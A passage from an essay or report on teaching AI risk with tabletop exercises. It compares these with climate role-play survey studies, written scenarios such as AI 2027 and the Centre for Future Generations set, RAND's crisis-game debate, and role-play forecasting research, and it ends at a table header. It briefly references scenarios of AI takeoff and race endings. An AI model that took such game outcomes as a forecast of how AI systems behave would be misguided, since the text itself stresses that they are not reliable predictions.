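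Some newcomers did play in mixed groups, but their experience may not be a good guide to a class where everyone is new. Teams most often had two or three members. A newcomer who shared a team with an AI researcher could ask why chips mattered or whether a plan was technically possible, and may have learned as much from the answers as from the game. In a class of newcomers, only the facilitator, who is already busy, can answer such questions.

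Players' knowledge also affects which problems they reach. The facilitators found that as players came to know more about AI risk between 2020 and 2024, games focused more on the difficult parts of race dynamics and coordination. Players with a technical background often focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance and markets. Newcomers may spend more of the session working out the basics, or follow whichever problem the facilitator describes most vividly.

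It's unclear whether newcomers would learn more or less than the players in this expert-heavy sample. They might learn more, since experts have less left to learn. But experts can also connect events in a game to what they already know, and newcomers might miss the point of an event that an expert would find revealing.

### A climate role-play with before-and-after surveys

Climate games are a small part of the large literature on teaching with simulations, but one of them, World Climate, closely resembles the AI exercises and has much better data. Players represent six delegations at United Nations climate talks, including the United States, China and India. They read a two-page briefing, hear a short talk and negotiate over emissions, forests and money. The facilitator then enters their pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS, which shows how much the world would warm by 2100.

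In the designers' experience, the first pledges always miss the target of well below 2 °C and often lead to warming of about 3.3 °C, much like the real pledges under the Paris Agreement. The delegations negotiate once or twice more and then hold a debrief. The session takes one and a half to three hours.

Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed participants ranging from schoolchildren to climate professionals in 39 sessions in eight countries. Participants filled in one survey before the session and another after it, with a gap of a few minutes to several days between survey and session. Of the 2,042 people who took part, 42 per cent provided a usable pair of surveys.

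The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Subject of the questions | Kind of outcome | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human causes of climate change | Knowledge | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Impacts of climate change | Knowledge | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| How carbon dioxide builds up | Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency | Attitude | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | Attitude | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
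| Intention to act | Stated intention | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The effect size, known as Cohen's d, compares the change in the average with how widely people's scores vary:

d = (average after − average before) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, a measure of spread, before and after the session. For urgency, the average rose by 0.05 and both standard deviations were 0.13, so d is 0.05 / 0.13, or about 0.38. By the usual convention, 0.3 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so all six gains were small at most. They are still very unlikely to be due to chance, because more than 750 people answered each set of questions.

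The question about carbon dioxide is the most interesting for designers of AI exercises because it tests causal understanding. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises as long as people emit more than oceans, plants and soils remove, but many people, including highly educated ones, believe it will stop rising once emissions stop rising. People currently emit about twice as much as is removed. If emissions fell from 100 units a year to 75 while removals stayed at 50, the air would still gain 25 units every year.

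Participants run into this mistake during the game. They pledge to cut emissions, see the concentration keep climbing and ask why, and the facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub that fills faster than it drains. The share of correct answers rose from a third to a half, which is a real improvement on a difficult idea, but half of the respondents still got it wrong straight after a session that demonstrated it.

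An AI exercise can teach race dynamics in much the same way as the climate simulator C-ROADS teaches about climate, when a player's sensible plan fails and the player wants to know why. In C-ROADS, the plan fails because of a model that closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850, and participants can change the model's assumptions to see how much the answer depends on them. In an AI exercise, the plan fails because of dice, a rule or the facilitator's judgement, and there are no records of past AI takeoffs to compare with the result.

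### How much of the gain came from the game?

The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the game taught participants more than an ordinary lesson would have. Besides playing the game, participants read a briefing, heard a talk and took part in a debrief, and any of these could have taught them something. If a class's score rose from 50 to 60 after a session, but a similar class gained the same 10 points from an ordinary lesson, the game would have no advantage as a way to teach those facts.

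The first survey might also have made people think about the subject and answer differently the next time. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest giving the first survey only to some participants, chosen at random, and comparing the game with conventional teaching. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions, and did not survey them again later to see whether the gains lasted.

The gains don't seem to have depended on participants choosing to come. The 44 per cent who had to attend as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change gained about as much as the rest. In the United States, opponents of government regulation started out less convinced than supporters that humans cause climate change, but after the session the two groups' answers no longer differed significantly. A session about AI may therefore also reach sceptical newcomers, though many people's views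 on AI aren't tied to their politics in the same way.

The participants in this study who most resemble newcomers are those who knew or cared least at the start. Among the third who scored lowest on urgency, the effect size was 0.86, and for intention to act it was 0.85. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that the simulation worked well for people who began with little knowledge or concern, and that those who already scored highly had little room to improve.

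Regression to the mean probably explains part of this difference. Some people score low on a survey partly by chance, perhaps because they were tired or misread a question. They tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if they have learned nothing. Similarly, people who score high partly by chance tend to score lower the next time.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The lowest third on urgency rose by 0.10, and the highest third fell by 0.01. Suppose the game raised both groups by the same amount g, while chance pulled each of them towards the middle by the same amount r:

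g + r = 0.10

g − r = −0.01

Solving these gives g = 0.045 and r = 0.055. On these assumptions, the game accounts for less than half of the gain in the lowest group, and its effect is close to the average gain of 0.05 among all participants. The same calculation for hope and intention to act also gives results close to the overall averages. Lack of room to improve can't easily explain the whole pattern either, because the highest third on hope started at only 0.78 out of 1 and still fell slightly. These calculations are only approximate, since chance doesn't have to move both groups equally, but they mean the study is not good evidence that beginners gain more than everyone else.

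### Does worry help people learn?

World Climate participants who came to feel more urgency tended to report a stronger intention to act and a greater desire to learn more. Increased hope was also linked to both outcomes, but more weakly. Gains in knowledge were not significantly linked to either. People who felt more urgency before the session learned more about the impacts of climate change.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence that feelings move people to learn and act more than facts do. They suggest that the fear is productive because participants see the consequences of their own decisions instead of hearing a frightening message from someone else. This is plausible, but the results only show that the answers are correlated, which could happen if people who enjoyed the session gave higher ratings on every question about feelings and intentions.

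If the pattern holds for AI, an exercise that worries newcomers could lead them to read more about it afterwards, even if they picked up few facts on the day. But a teacher couldn't count the worry itself as learning. Scientists broadly agree that climate change calls for urgent action, so participants who feel more urgency after a climate exercise have moved closer to the scientific view. Experts on AI, however, disagree widely about how worried people should be, and unlucky dice rolls in a game could leave a newcomer more worried than many of them.

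### When players rate their own learning

For many games, the only evidence of learning is a questionnaire after play. In *ClimarisQ*, Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 77 users of a free climate game for phones and browsers. The player is a public decision-maker who accepts or rejects advisers' proposals and loses if ecology, money or popularity falls to zero. Extreme weather becomes more likely as emissions accumulate, but the player can't predict when it will strike.

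Users rated the scientific content at 4.4 out of 5. Many said they hadn't learned new facts, often because they already knew the science. Several of them added that the game helped them appreciate how hard it is to balance environmental aims against money and public support. Most reported no substantial change in their everyday lives.

These results concern confidence and opinion, because the questionnaire didn't test what respondents knew or how well they made decisions. The study had no survey before play, no control group and no later follow-up. Respondents volunteered, and nobody asked them how long they had played or whether they had a facilitator. Faranda and colleagues also designed the game, and they say they use "learning" to mean what users felt they had learned.

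The study is still a useful comparison for Intelligence Rising, because both samples were largely educated people who already knew the subject. In both, these informed players said they had gained a better sense of trade-offs and complexity. That may be what a strategy game offers well-informed players. A newcomer has to learn the facts as well, and may not notice a trade-off between two unfamiliar things.

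Faranda and colleagues mention dozens of facilitated ClimarisQ sessions with thousands of non-specialists, including schoolchildren, and consistently positive feedback. They also cite a review of 46 studies of games about adapting to climate change, which found overwhelmingly positive outcomes, such as trust between participants and enthusiasm for learning. Trust and enthusiasm are welcome in a classroom, but they aren't proof of learning, and neither was the enthusiasm Bloomfield reported in 1959.

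Encouraging results can also fail to replicate. Earlier research on a game designed to protect people from fake news reported that players improved, but a later study of the same game found no significant improvement. A single successful evaluation, especially by a game's own designers, is therefore inconclusive and a reason to run another.

### Games about AI as it is today

Some designers have tested games about how present-day AI works. In one exploratory study, players of a board game that teaches AI literacy without a computer took tests before and after play. The results suggest better understanding and more interest. In another project, young people played two games with generative AI, which produces text or images on request. They noticed bias in the output and connected it to real-world inequality. These players were closer to newcomers, but they could examine the AI they were learning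 about, and nobody can examine a superintelligence.

Other projects use games to collect data from players, which is different from measuring what they learn. RAi UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, adapted a megagame to collect such data and ran it in the United Kingdom and Australia. Players faced decisions about misinformation, fairness and how far to trust an AI's recommendations. They were students, researchers and practitioners interested in AI, digital technology or behavioural science, so again few of them were probably newcomers.

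In *Ethical playgrounds* (Mehnert, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), players form a "Citizen World Council" that guides four technologies, including AI that processes language. The game is meant to encourage reflection and bring out what citizens know, feel and value. A record of players' views can help policymakers, but it doesn't show whether the game changed those views.

### What carries over to a subject without agreed answers

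The climate results apply best to the parts of an AI exercise that have right answers. In a few hours, newcomers could plausibly make small gains on questions such as why chips matter or why a stolen model is so valuable. There is little reason to expect larger gains than in World Climate. An AI exercise usually takes longer, but its players have more unfamiliar ideas to absorb, and a facilitator has to improvise much of what a tested computer model does in the climate game.

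The facilitator's skill may also matter more in an AI exercise than in World Climate. People who had taught themselves to run World Climate from online materials got about the same results as the project's own team, except that their participants gained less hope. But they didn't have to decide how much the planet would warm, whereas the facilitator of an AI exercise has to decide whether a treaty holds or a cyberattack works. If an inexperienced facilitator rules poorly, players could learn the wrong lesson.

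Causal understanding is harder to mark, but a question about it can have a right answer if it states its assumptions. Although nobody knows whether real AI companies will race to the end, a newcomer can work out why removing the prize changes B's best choice in the invented race between companies A and B. A correct answer would show that the newcomer understood the mechanism, whatever they believed about the real companies.

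Practical judgement is the aim with the least evidence behind it. Rooney-Varga and colleagues measured knowledge, feelings and intentions, and Faranda and colleagues asked for opinions. Neither group tested whether players made better decisions in a new situation. For AI, such a test would need experts to agree on which decisions were better, and they might not. They could more easily agree on whether a player had asked who could verify a treaty before signing it, or had checked what a safety test could detect before relying on the result.

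## How does playing a future compare with reading or writing one?

A tabletop exercise takes a dozen people an afternoon. They could instead read a scenario at home or try to write one, so an organiser needs a reason to choose the exercise. The World Climate study doesn't show whether playing works better than reading, because it had no group that read about the climate instead of negotiating over it. The comparison below is therefore based mostly on how the three methods work.

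### One story or several

Written scenarios and crisis games both came partly from RAND. Herman Kahn, a strategist there in the 1950s, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow, so that officials would think about decisions they preferred to avoid. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell adapted the technique for corporate use. They gave managers some stories in which oil producers restricted supply and others that were more comfortable, and the managers could ask what Shell would do in each.

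Scenario planners identify very important uncertainties they can't resolve, then write a future for each main combination of outcomes. A simple version for AI could use two uncertainties, whether progress is slow or fast and whether the United States and China cooperate or compete, which gives four futures. The planners then test each plan against all four.

Suppose a government is choosing between two plans, and its advisers score the likely results from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

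| Plan | Slow progress, cooperation | Slow progress, rivalry | Fast progress, cooperation | Fast progress, rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate when problems appear | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Set up an inspection agency now | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

An official who had read only a story about fast progress and rivalry would choose the agency, and one who had read only about slow progress would wait. An official who compared all four futures would see that the agency never scores below 5, while waiting could go very badly.

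Even with all four futures scored, the official still needs to know how likely fast progress is. If cooperation and rivalry are equally likely, waiting scores 7.5 on average when progress is slow and 2 when it is fast, while the agency scores 5.5 and 6. The agency is better on average only if the chance of fast progress is above one in three. Scenario planners often refuse to estimate that chance, so the official has to get an estimate elsewhere.

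*AI 2027* covers roughly the last column of the table in far more detail. It follows one path month by month, and that path splits only near the end. The AI Futures Project says its goal is predictive accuracy and invites readers to publish their disagreements, so that people can judge years later who was right. A set of contrasting futures is much harder to prove wrong, because almost anything that happens will resemble one of them.

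### How the Centre for Future Generations built its set

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* is a set of scenarios for policymakers that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on from August 2024 to April 2025. Its team thought two uncertainties were too few for advanced AI and started with 25.

The team then removed factors that mainly work through others, such as a public backlash, and factors that mainly result from others, such as job losses. Nine remained:

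- AI agents that reliably do routine office tasks;
- AI that makes AI research at least three times faster;
- guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse;
- an alignment method that works even when humans can no longer check an AI's answers;
- an American lead over China of less than a year;
- one developer at least a year ahead of all others;
- powerful models that anyone can download;
- large state-backed AI projects in both the United States and China, each meant to beat the other;
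- a binding agreement to restrict AI development among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU.

Each of the nine factors is either true or false in a given future, so there are 512 combinations. The team dropped those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out futures with a state-backed arms race but no automated AI research, because governments would have less reason to treat AI as a matter of national security without that automation.

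CFG describes four exclusions of this kind. Two concern automated research, alignment and the arms race, and together leave 5 of the 8 combinations of those factors. The third leaves 7 of the 8 combinations of the American lead, the front-runner and the agreement. The fourth leaves 3 of the 4 combinations of downloadable models and guardrails. No exclusion affects office agents, so both values remain possible. These rules alone would have left the team with 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. Narrowing these to about ten stories took a lot of judgement about which differences would matter to a policymaker.

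The team excluded some futures for reasons other than likelihood. It thought it plausible that powerful downloadable models would exist without large-scale misuse, but left this future out because policymakers had more to learn from the futures with misuse. Newcomers therefore can't infer the odds by counting the good and bad endings in the set. The team also considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

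Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. In the first version of the arms race, competition between the United States and China led to acute conflict. After feedback that the two might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, the team wrote both endings. It also added an ending to its takeoff scenario after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models that anyone could download.

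The final stories fall into five groups: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Some share the same opening years and split at a particular event, so a reader can see what made the difference. The numbers also differ between groups. For example, the computation needed for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold each year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Takeoff.

### How *AI 2027* was written

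Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with events up to the middle of 2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over.

H. A. DeWeerd, who designed scenarios at RAND, complained in 1974 that people often began with the crisis they wanted and worked backwards, filling in whatever context would lead to it. Writing forwards helps avoid this. The AI Futures Project reports that it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending, but this applies better to the race ending, which it wrote first. It wrote the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so including that ending isn't evidence that the team thought the two were about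 equally likely.

The story also has less evidence behind it as it goes on. For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up AI research, which changes those trends, and the authors consider this part much less predictable.

AI 2027 reports that composing the whole picture helped its writers notice connections they had missed and change their minds about how likely some possibilities were. A reader is given those connections, which is quicker and easier but probably provides less practice at finding them. The project planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which would encourage some readers to write their own. A teacher could do this on a small scale by asking students to continue the story from a particular month.

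### A stolen model, three ways

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese intelligence is planning in mid-2026 to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server. The spies think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders can steal the current model now, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

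A newcomer who reads this passage learns in a few minutes why a thief might choose to wait. But they don't have to make that choice themselves, and can easily finish reading without asking whether waiting makes sense.

Somebody writing the passage has to ask. According to the scenario, the current model could make China's research almost 50 per cent faster, while its successor triples the speed of OpenBrain's. Suppose for simplicity that China would get the same benefit from each, that it has one attempt, and that only the next 12 months matter. A theft now has an 80 per cent chance of success. If it works, China does 18 months' worth of research in the year, and if it fails, 12:

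0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 12 = 16.8

If China waits six months, it does six months of ordinary research first. With the better model, it then does 18 months' worth in the remaining six, for a total of 24. If q is the chance that the later theft works, China can expect:

24q + 12(1 − q) = 12 + 12q

Waiting is better if q is above 0.4. If only nine months matter, the threshold rises to 0.6, because China has less time to use the better model. So if a leader feels short of time, the writer has a reason to make that leader steal early.

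Anyone can check this reasoning. A critic might object that China has much less computing power than OpenBrain and would gain less from either model, or that 80 per cent is too optimistic. The writer can change the number and see whether the story still makes sense. But one person is writing both sides, so if OpenBrain protects its server with a decoy file, the writer already knows it's a decoy.

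CFG treats theft more abstractly. Poor security is one of the factors its team removed from the core list because it works through other factors. It makes powerful downloadable models more likely and can help China catch up. Readers can see from this that a successful theft and a Chinese breakthrough can lead to a similar balance of power. But this approach leaves out the suspicion that follows a theft, which may affect whether the two countries can still negotiate.

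In a game, the suspicion comes from the players. The player running China in Intelligence Rising has to guess how much the Americans have spent on security, and the Americans have to guess whether anybody is planning to break in. An American player could announce a security programme that doesn't exist. The Chinese player might believe it and steal at once, or give up on theft and attack the data centres instead. The calculation above includes neither response, and it assumed that OpenBrain would not react.

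In the AI Futures Project's exercise, China already has the model in the opening briefing, so players have to deal with the consequences rather than make this decision about it. Whichever game they play, the chance that a theft works comes from a rule, a die or the facilitator, so players don't learn whether 80 per cent is realistic.

### The methods side by side

The entries in this table are judgements, apart from the figures.

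| | Playing | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the thinking? | Players choose; the facilitator works out the results | Mostly the author | The writer, on every side |
| Can a rival surprise you? | Yes, if other people play rivals | The author can surprise you, but nobody reacts to you | Rarely, unless a critic steps in |
| Can others check the reasoning? | Only if someone records the rulings | Yes, line by line | Yes, once there is a draft |
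| How many futures? | One per session | Two endings in *AI 2027*; about ten stories in CFG's set | As many as the writer has time for |
| What does it cost? | About four hours per player, plus a facilitator | The reader's time | Anything from an evening to many months |
| How many people can it reach? | 8 to 14 at a time in the AI Futures Project's exercise | Anyone who can get the text | Few, because someone has to respond to each draft |

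Text's clearest advantage over exercises is that it can reach more people. To put 1,000 newcomers through a four-hour exercise in groups of 14, organisers would need 72 sessions and 288 hours of a facilitator's time. Groups of 8 would require 125 sessions and 500 hours. A good written scenario takes a lot of work to produce, but that work is done once, and each additional reader costs the publisher almost nothing.

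Written scenarios are also easier to check for inconsistencies. CFG defines a narrow American lead as less than one year in its list of factors, but as at least one year when it later explains why it excluded certain combinations. This is probably a slip, and a careful reader can find it because both definitions are in print. If a facilitator treated a treaty as binding in the second round of an exercise and as optional in the fifth, the players might not notice, and nobody could look it up afterwards.

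A single session covers fewer futures than either text, but several sessions can cover more. If five groups start from the same situation, they produce five histories, and the players can compare where those histories diverged. A class that plays once gets one history and can't tell which parts of it were due to luck.

### The argument at RAND

Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, all then connected with RAND, disagreed about the value of crisis games. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), they exchanged drafts through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine felt that the issues were still relevant 27 years later, and RAND published the exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (1991).

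The subject they were arguing about suited games unusually well. *Crisis Games and RAND* points out that the two superpowers mattered so much more than other countries that organisers could make up everyone else's moves. The stakes were high and time was short, so top leaders would have made the decisions themselves. Nuclear weapons also made earlier wars a poor guide. An AI takeoff involves a similar rivalry and is at least as novel. But companies build the technology, and events may take months or years instead of days, so many important decisions would fall to people nobody in the room is playing.

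In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) compared decisions in three kinds of game with those in real crises, and they thank Levine as one of the participants. They judged the cost of such games to be moderate compared with other ways of doing the research. Levine was more critical because he thought games displaced analysis.

His case is easy to see from the hours involved. Twelve people who play for four hours use 48 working hours between them, more than a full week for one analyst. In that time, the analyst could find out how companies actually protect their model weights, or what past governments did when they wanted control of a private technology. The players might have a lively afternoon but only guess at the answers.

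Levine also doubted the value of the guesses. Players differ from the people they represent, and an imagined future departs from the present in ways nobody can check. He called these problems "ersatz people" and "ersatz history". He thought they would distort any ideas that came out of a game, and that a future people had played could come to seem more probable than the ones they hadn't. He also warned that many readers would mistake a game's result for a policy conclusion if a report worded it like one. These concerns apply more strongly to games about AI, because a newcomer is a poor substitute for the Chinese leadership and any human is a poor substitute for a superintelligence.

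Jones answered the complaint about ersatz history by arguing that organisers could start from current events and add only future equipment. He expected the conflicts between Israel and its neighbours, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, to last for years, so a game set a few years ahead could safely include them. He didn't claim that this was a perfect way to plan for the future, but he thought it was better than some alternatives, such as refighting the last war.

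His recipe still works for the opening of an AI exercise, since the rivalry between the United States and China and the importance of Taiwan are already in the news. It works less well later on, because future AI may change how governments and companies make decisions, and in some games an AI is one of the players.

Schelling defended games on different grounds. For him, a game needed at least two separate groups of decision makers, neither of which could see the other's plans or information. RAND's Day After exercises, where everyone advises the same president, wouldn't count. Separate groups really do misunderstand each other as they bargain, threaten and try, sometimes unsuccessfully, to make their intentions clear. Schelling thought that a person working alone, or a team working together, couldn't reproduce these interactions.

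He compared the problem to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The person who hid the face can't stop seeing it, so they have to show the drawing to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find. Similarly, an American official may think an offer of mutual inspections is obviously friendly. A player representing China, who doesn't know why the official made the offer, may see a plan to put spies in Chinese data centres.

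Thomas Schelling compared games with ordinary analysis in a 1987 essay, which the blog post *Thomas Schelling: A Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things That Would Never Occur to Him* (2020) quotes at length. He says games motivate people, help players memorise the streets of Berlin faster than a map would, and let officials mock their own government's policies or try out ones they wouldn't yet propose seriously. He concedes that none of this means ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same insights. But he argues that analysts, however rigorous, can't identify what would never have occurred to them.

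Much of this is compatible with what Levine believed, because Schelling defends games as a way to discover possibilities, while most of Levine's objections are about what people may conclude from them. A player's idea of faking a security programme may be new to everyone in the room, and analysts can then study whether a real company could do it. Levine and Schelling disagree about whether such discoveries are worth the hours a game takes, and whether people could make them with less effort in another way.

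Levine's case for the easier alternative to a game is better than Schelling's famous sentence suggests. If I can't list what would never occur to me, I need another person, but that person doesn't have to be an opponent in a game. Any of the reviewers of *AI 2027* could have pointed out something missing from it. The blog post that quotes Schelling adds that even a simple economic model can lead people to possibilities they hadn't considered, because they have to write down their assumptions and follow them through.

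But reviewers normally see the whole draft, including what each side is hiding, so they can't misread an American offer themselves, even if they can point out that China might. Schelling's defence is therefore more convincing for threats, promises and trust than for technologies or events that an expert could simply mention.

Newcomers have good reason to read before they play. A scenario written by experts will contain many more ideas about AI that are new to them than a room of other newcomers is likely to think of. Even without much knowledge, newcomers can give each other the experience of being misunderstood.

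### Does playing a scenario test it?

The AI Futures Project combines playing and writing. Its early exercises informed the scenario *AI 2027*, which then provided the opening situation and the pace of AI progress for later exercises.

A newcomer who reads the scenario and then plays the exercise meets the same assumptions twice. If both end with the United States and China racing, the newcomer may take this as confirmation from two sources when much of it comes from one. Even CFG's scenarios aren't fully independent of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who advised on them, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s computing projections as an upper bound for most of its yearly estimates.

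The loop can test some assumptions about people, such as the designers' expectation that governments wouldn't intervene much before a company had automated the work of a research engineer. If former officials kept nationalising companies before that point in games that started earlier, the designers would have a reason to reconsider. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the players know the role, so a class of newcomers would be a much weaker test than a group of officials.

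Playing can't test the assumptions that organisers put in before anyone arrives, such as the speed of takeoff. Suppose that half of all games with a fast takeoff end in disaster, and one in ten with a slow takeoff. An organiser who runs only fast games will find a disaster rate of about 50 per cent, and will become more certain of that figure with every session. But if the chance of a fast takeoff in the real world is 20 per cent, the overall risk on these assumptions is:

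0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

A hundred more fast games would give a better estimate of the 0.5 and no information at all about the 0.2.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes two Cold War games built at RAND in the 1950s, one by mathematicians and the other by social scientists. Players in the mathematicians' game quickly launched nuclear weapons, while those in the social scientists' game held back. The article links this difference to how realistic the games were. If RAND had run only the mathematicians' game, repeating it would have seemed to confirm that leaders were quick to use nuclear weapons.

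To test an assumption, organisers have to change it and see what happens. The AI Futures Project did this by making one government more worried and more competent than expected. The opposite results for the United States and China came from single games, but they at least show that the usual endings depend on more than the technology.

The speed of takeoff is harder to vary. With three months per round, the one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* takes four rounds and a five-year takeoff takes 20, but an afternoon has room for at most eight. Organisers of a slow game would have to make each round cover at least seven or eight months and add more negotiations or policy actions to each, so that governments benefit from the extra time.

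Comparing scenarios is an easier way to do this. A teacher with three groups could start one from *AI 2027*, one from CFG's Plateau scenario and one from its Diplomacy scenario, and ask all three to play the same governments and companies. If every group ends up racing, the one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* can't be the whole explanation. If only the *AI 2027* group does, the takeoff speed may be part of the reason, and the students can debate whether that assumption is realistic.

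## Have these games and scenarios anticipated what happened?

A newcomer who has played through an AI takeoff comes away with expectations, for instance that companies won't stop for safety or that the country behind in the race will attack the leader. These expectations are useful only if the game resembled the world in the ways that gave rise to them. Whether real companies behave like players who have ten minutes left therefore matters far more than whether the game names the right president.

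Researchers have compared role-play with real decisions in short conflicts. By October 2026, enough had happened in AI to compare AI games and scenarios with real events too, though more roughly.

### Role-play and real conflicts

Most of the evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green combined new sessions with Armstrong's earlier ones to compare three ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. One group of 290 people, mostly students, made predictions using only their judgement. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, also made predictions. Another 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts.

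Each role-player in Green's sessions read a description of their role and then one of the situation. In a nurses' pay dispute, two people played the management, two the union and one a mediator. The role-players usually bargained for up to an hour and then chose the decision on a list that matched their own. Their forecast was correct if the real parties had made the same decision.

On average, 64 per cent of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 28 per cent for unaided judgement. Picking from the lists at random would have scored 27 per cent.

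*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
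| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telecoms company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers decide whether to buy new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

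Role-play did best in all eight. The most common role-play outcome matched what happened in seven of them, whereas the game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. This would have surprised many people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be, and the typical guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

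Green excluded one conflict because the parties didn't interact. The board of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers on the other side. Game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time and role-players 76 per cent. A company deciding by itself whether to release a risky AI model may resemble that board more than it resembles the nurses and their managers, so role-play may have less of an advantage there.

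### How strong is this evidence?

Critics of the 2002 study, including Erev and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might do better on some kinds of conflict than others. Green therefore chose the three new conflicts to match problems that game theorists had already tried to forecast. The game theorists' score improved to 39 per cent, but role-players scored 63 per cent on the same conflicts. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the original design had favoured game theory. He was not a neutral judge, since 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in that study came from work by him and his colleagues.

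Hindsight is another concern, because the researchers compiled the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over for all but two of the eight conflicts. Someone who knows that the Dutch government gave in to the artists may unintentionally describe the dispute in a way that makes that outcome seem natural. Green asked people with first-hand knowledge to check some of the descriptions, and a professor who had worked at the steel company considered the description of its dispute accurate. All three groups would have seen any remaining hints, so the hints can't easily explain why role-players did better.

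Participants might also have recognised a famous case. Green and Armstrong disguised most of the conflicts, and Green excluded the answer of a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest. One role-player recognised the steel company but didn't remember what it had decided.

The game theorists' results may not be a fair test of game theory. Only 23 took part across both studies, there is no sign that they built formal models, and several others declined because they thought the method didn't apply to such problems. So the studies are better evidence that role-play beats thinking alone than that it beats serious analysis.

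The 2005 study extends the earlier findings to new conflicts, but it isn't an independent replication. Green wrote at the time that he could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's. He also called for tests on unresolved conflicts, which would remove the problem of known outcomes.

### From one decision to a whole takeoff

Avin and colleagues cite this line of research in support of role-play about AI, but the tasks are very different. Green's participants had to predict one decision from a list that always included the right answer. The relevant parties were known, and the facts fit in a short description. An AI exercise covers a long series of decisions by parties who may not exist yet, and nobody can list the options in advance.

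Errors also build up. Suppose that a takeoff depends on six major decisions, that each one changes the situation for the next, and that players get each right 62 per cent of the time. The chance that they get the whole sequence right is:

0.62⁶ ≈ 0.06

Players could still learn from a game that goes wrong at the third decision, but they shouldn't treat its ending as a forecast. The calculation also overstates the chance of an accurate ending, because it leaves out everything the facilitator has to decide. In a game about AI, the facilitator has to decide how quickly AI improves or whether a cyberattack works, whereas nobody had to decide how rivers flow when students played Iraq and Syria.

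Green also had at least ten role-plays of each conflict and could look for the most common outcome, which a class that plays an AI exercise once can't do. The experiments therefore most strongly support having several groups role-play a single negotiation from the same starting point, for example to predict whether two governments will accept inspections.

### How Intelligence Rising has held up

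Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider the pace of progress in Intelligence Rising one of the game's successes. They had deliberately made it faster than their own median estimate, and by 2024 they found that the technology tree, designed by 2020, had been a surprisingly reasonable approximation of real progress. If so, their median estimate was too slow. Outsiders can't check this judgement, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't list when each technology was due in the game and when it arrived.

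The game's designers didn't foresee ChatGPT specifically, although they did include AI products that suddenly became popular. Their clearest miss was giving only a small part to start-ups and to models that anyone can download. OpenAI was in the game only indirectly, through Microsoft, which the designers had chosen as a team mainly because it invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. The game had no comparable place for Mistral, a French start-up, or for Meta's open models.

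This omission affects what newcomers learn. A treaty in a four-team game needs only four signatures, but if powerful models are freely available, many more people have to comply with it. RAND's FlowGPT exercise teaches this better, because a downloadable competitor undoes the ministers' first plan.

The games in the facilitators' study ended in July 2024, so events in 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test of the reported storylines. The verdicts in this table are matters of judgement.

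| Common storyline | Events in 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
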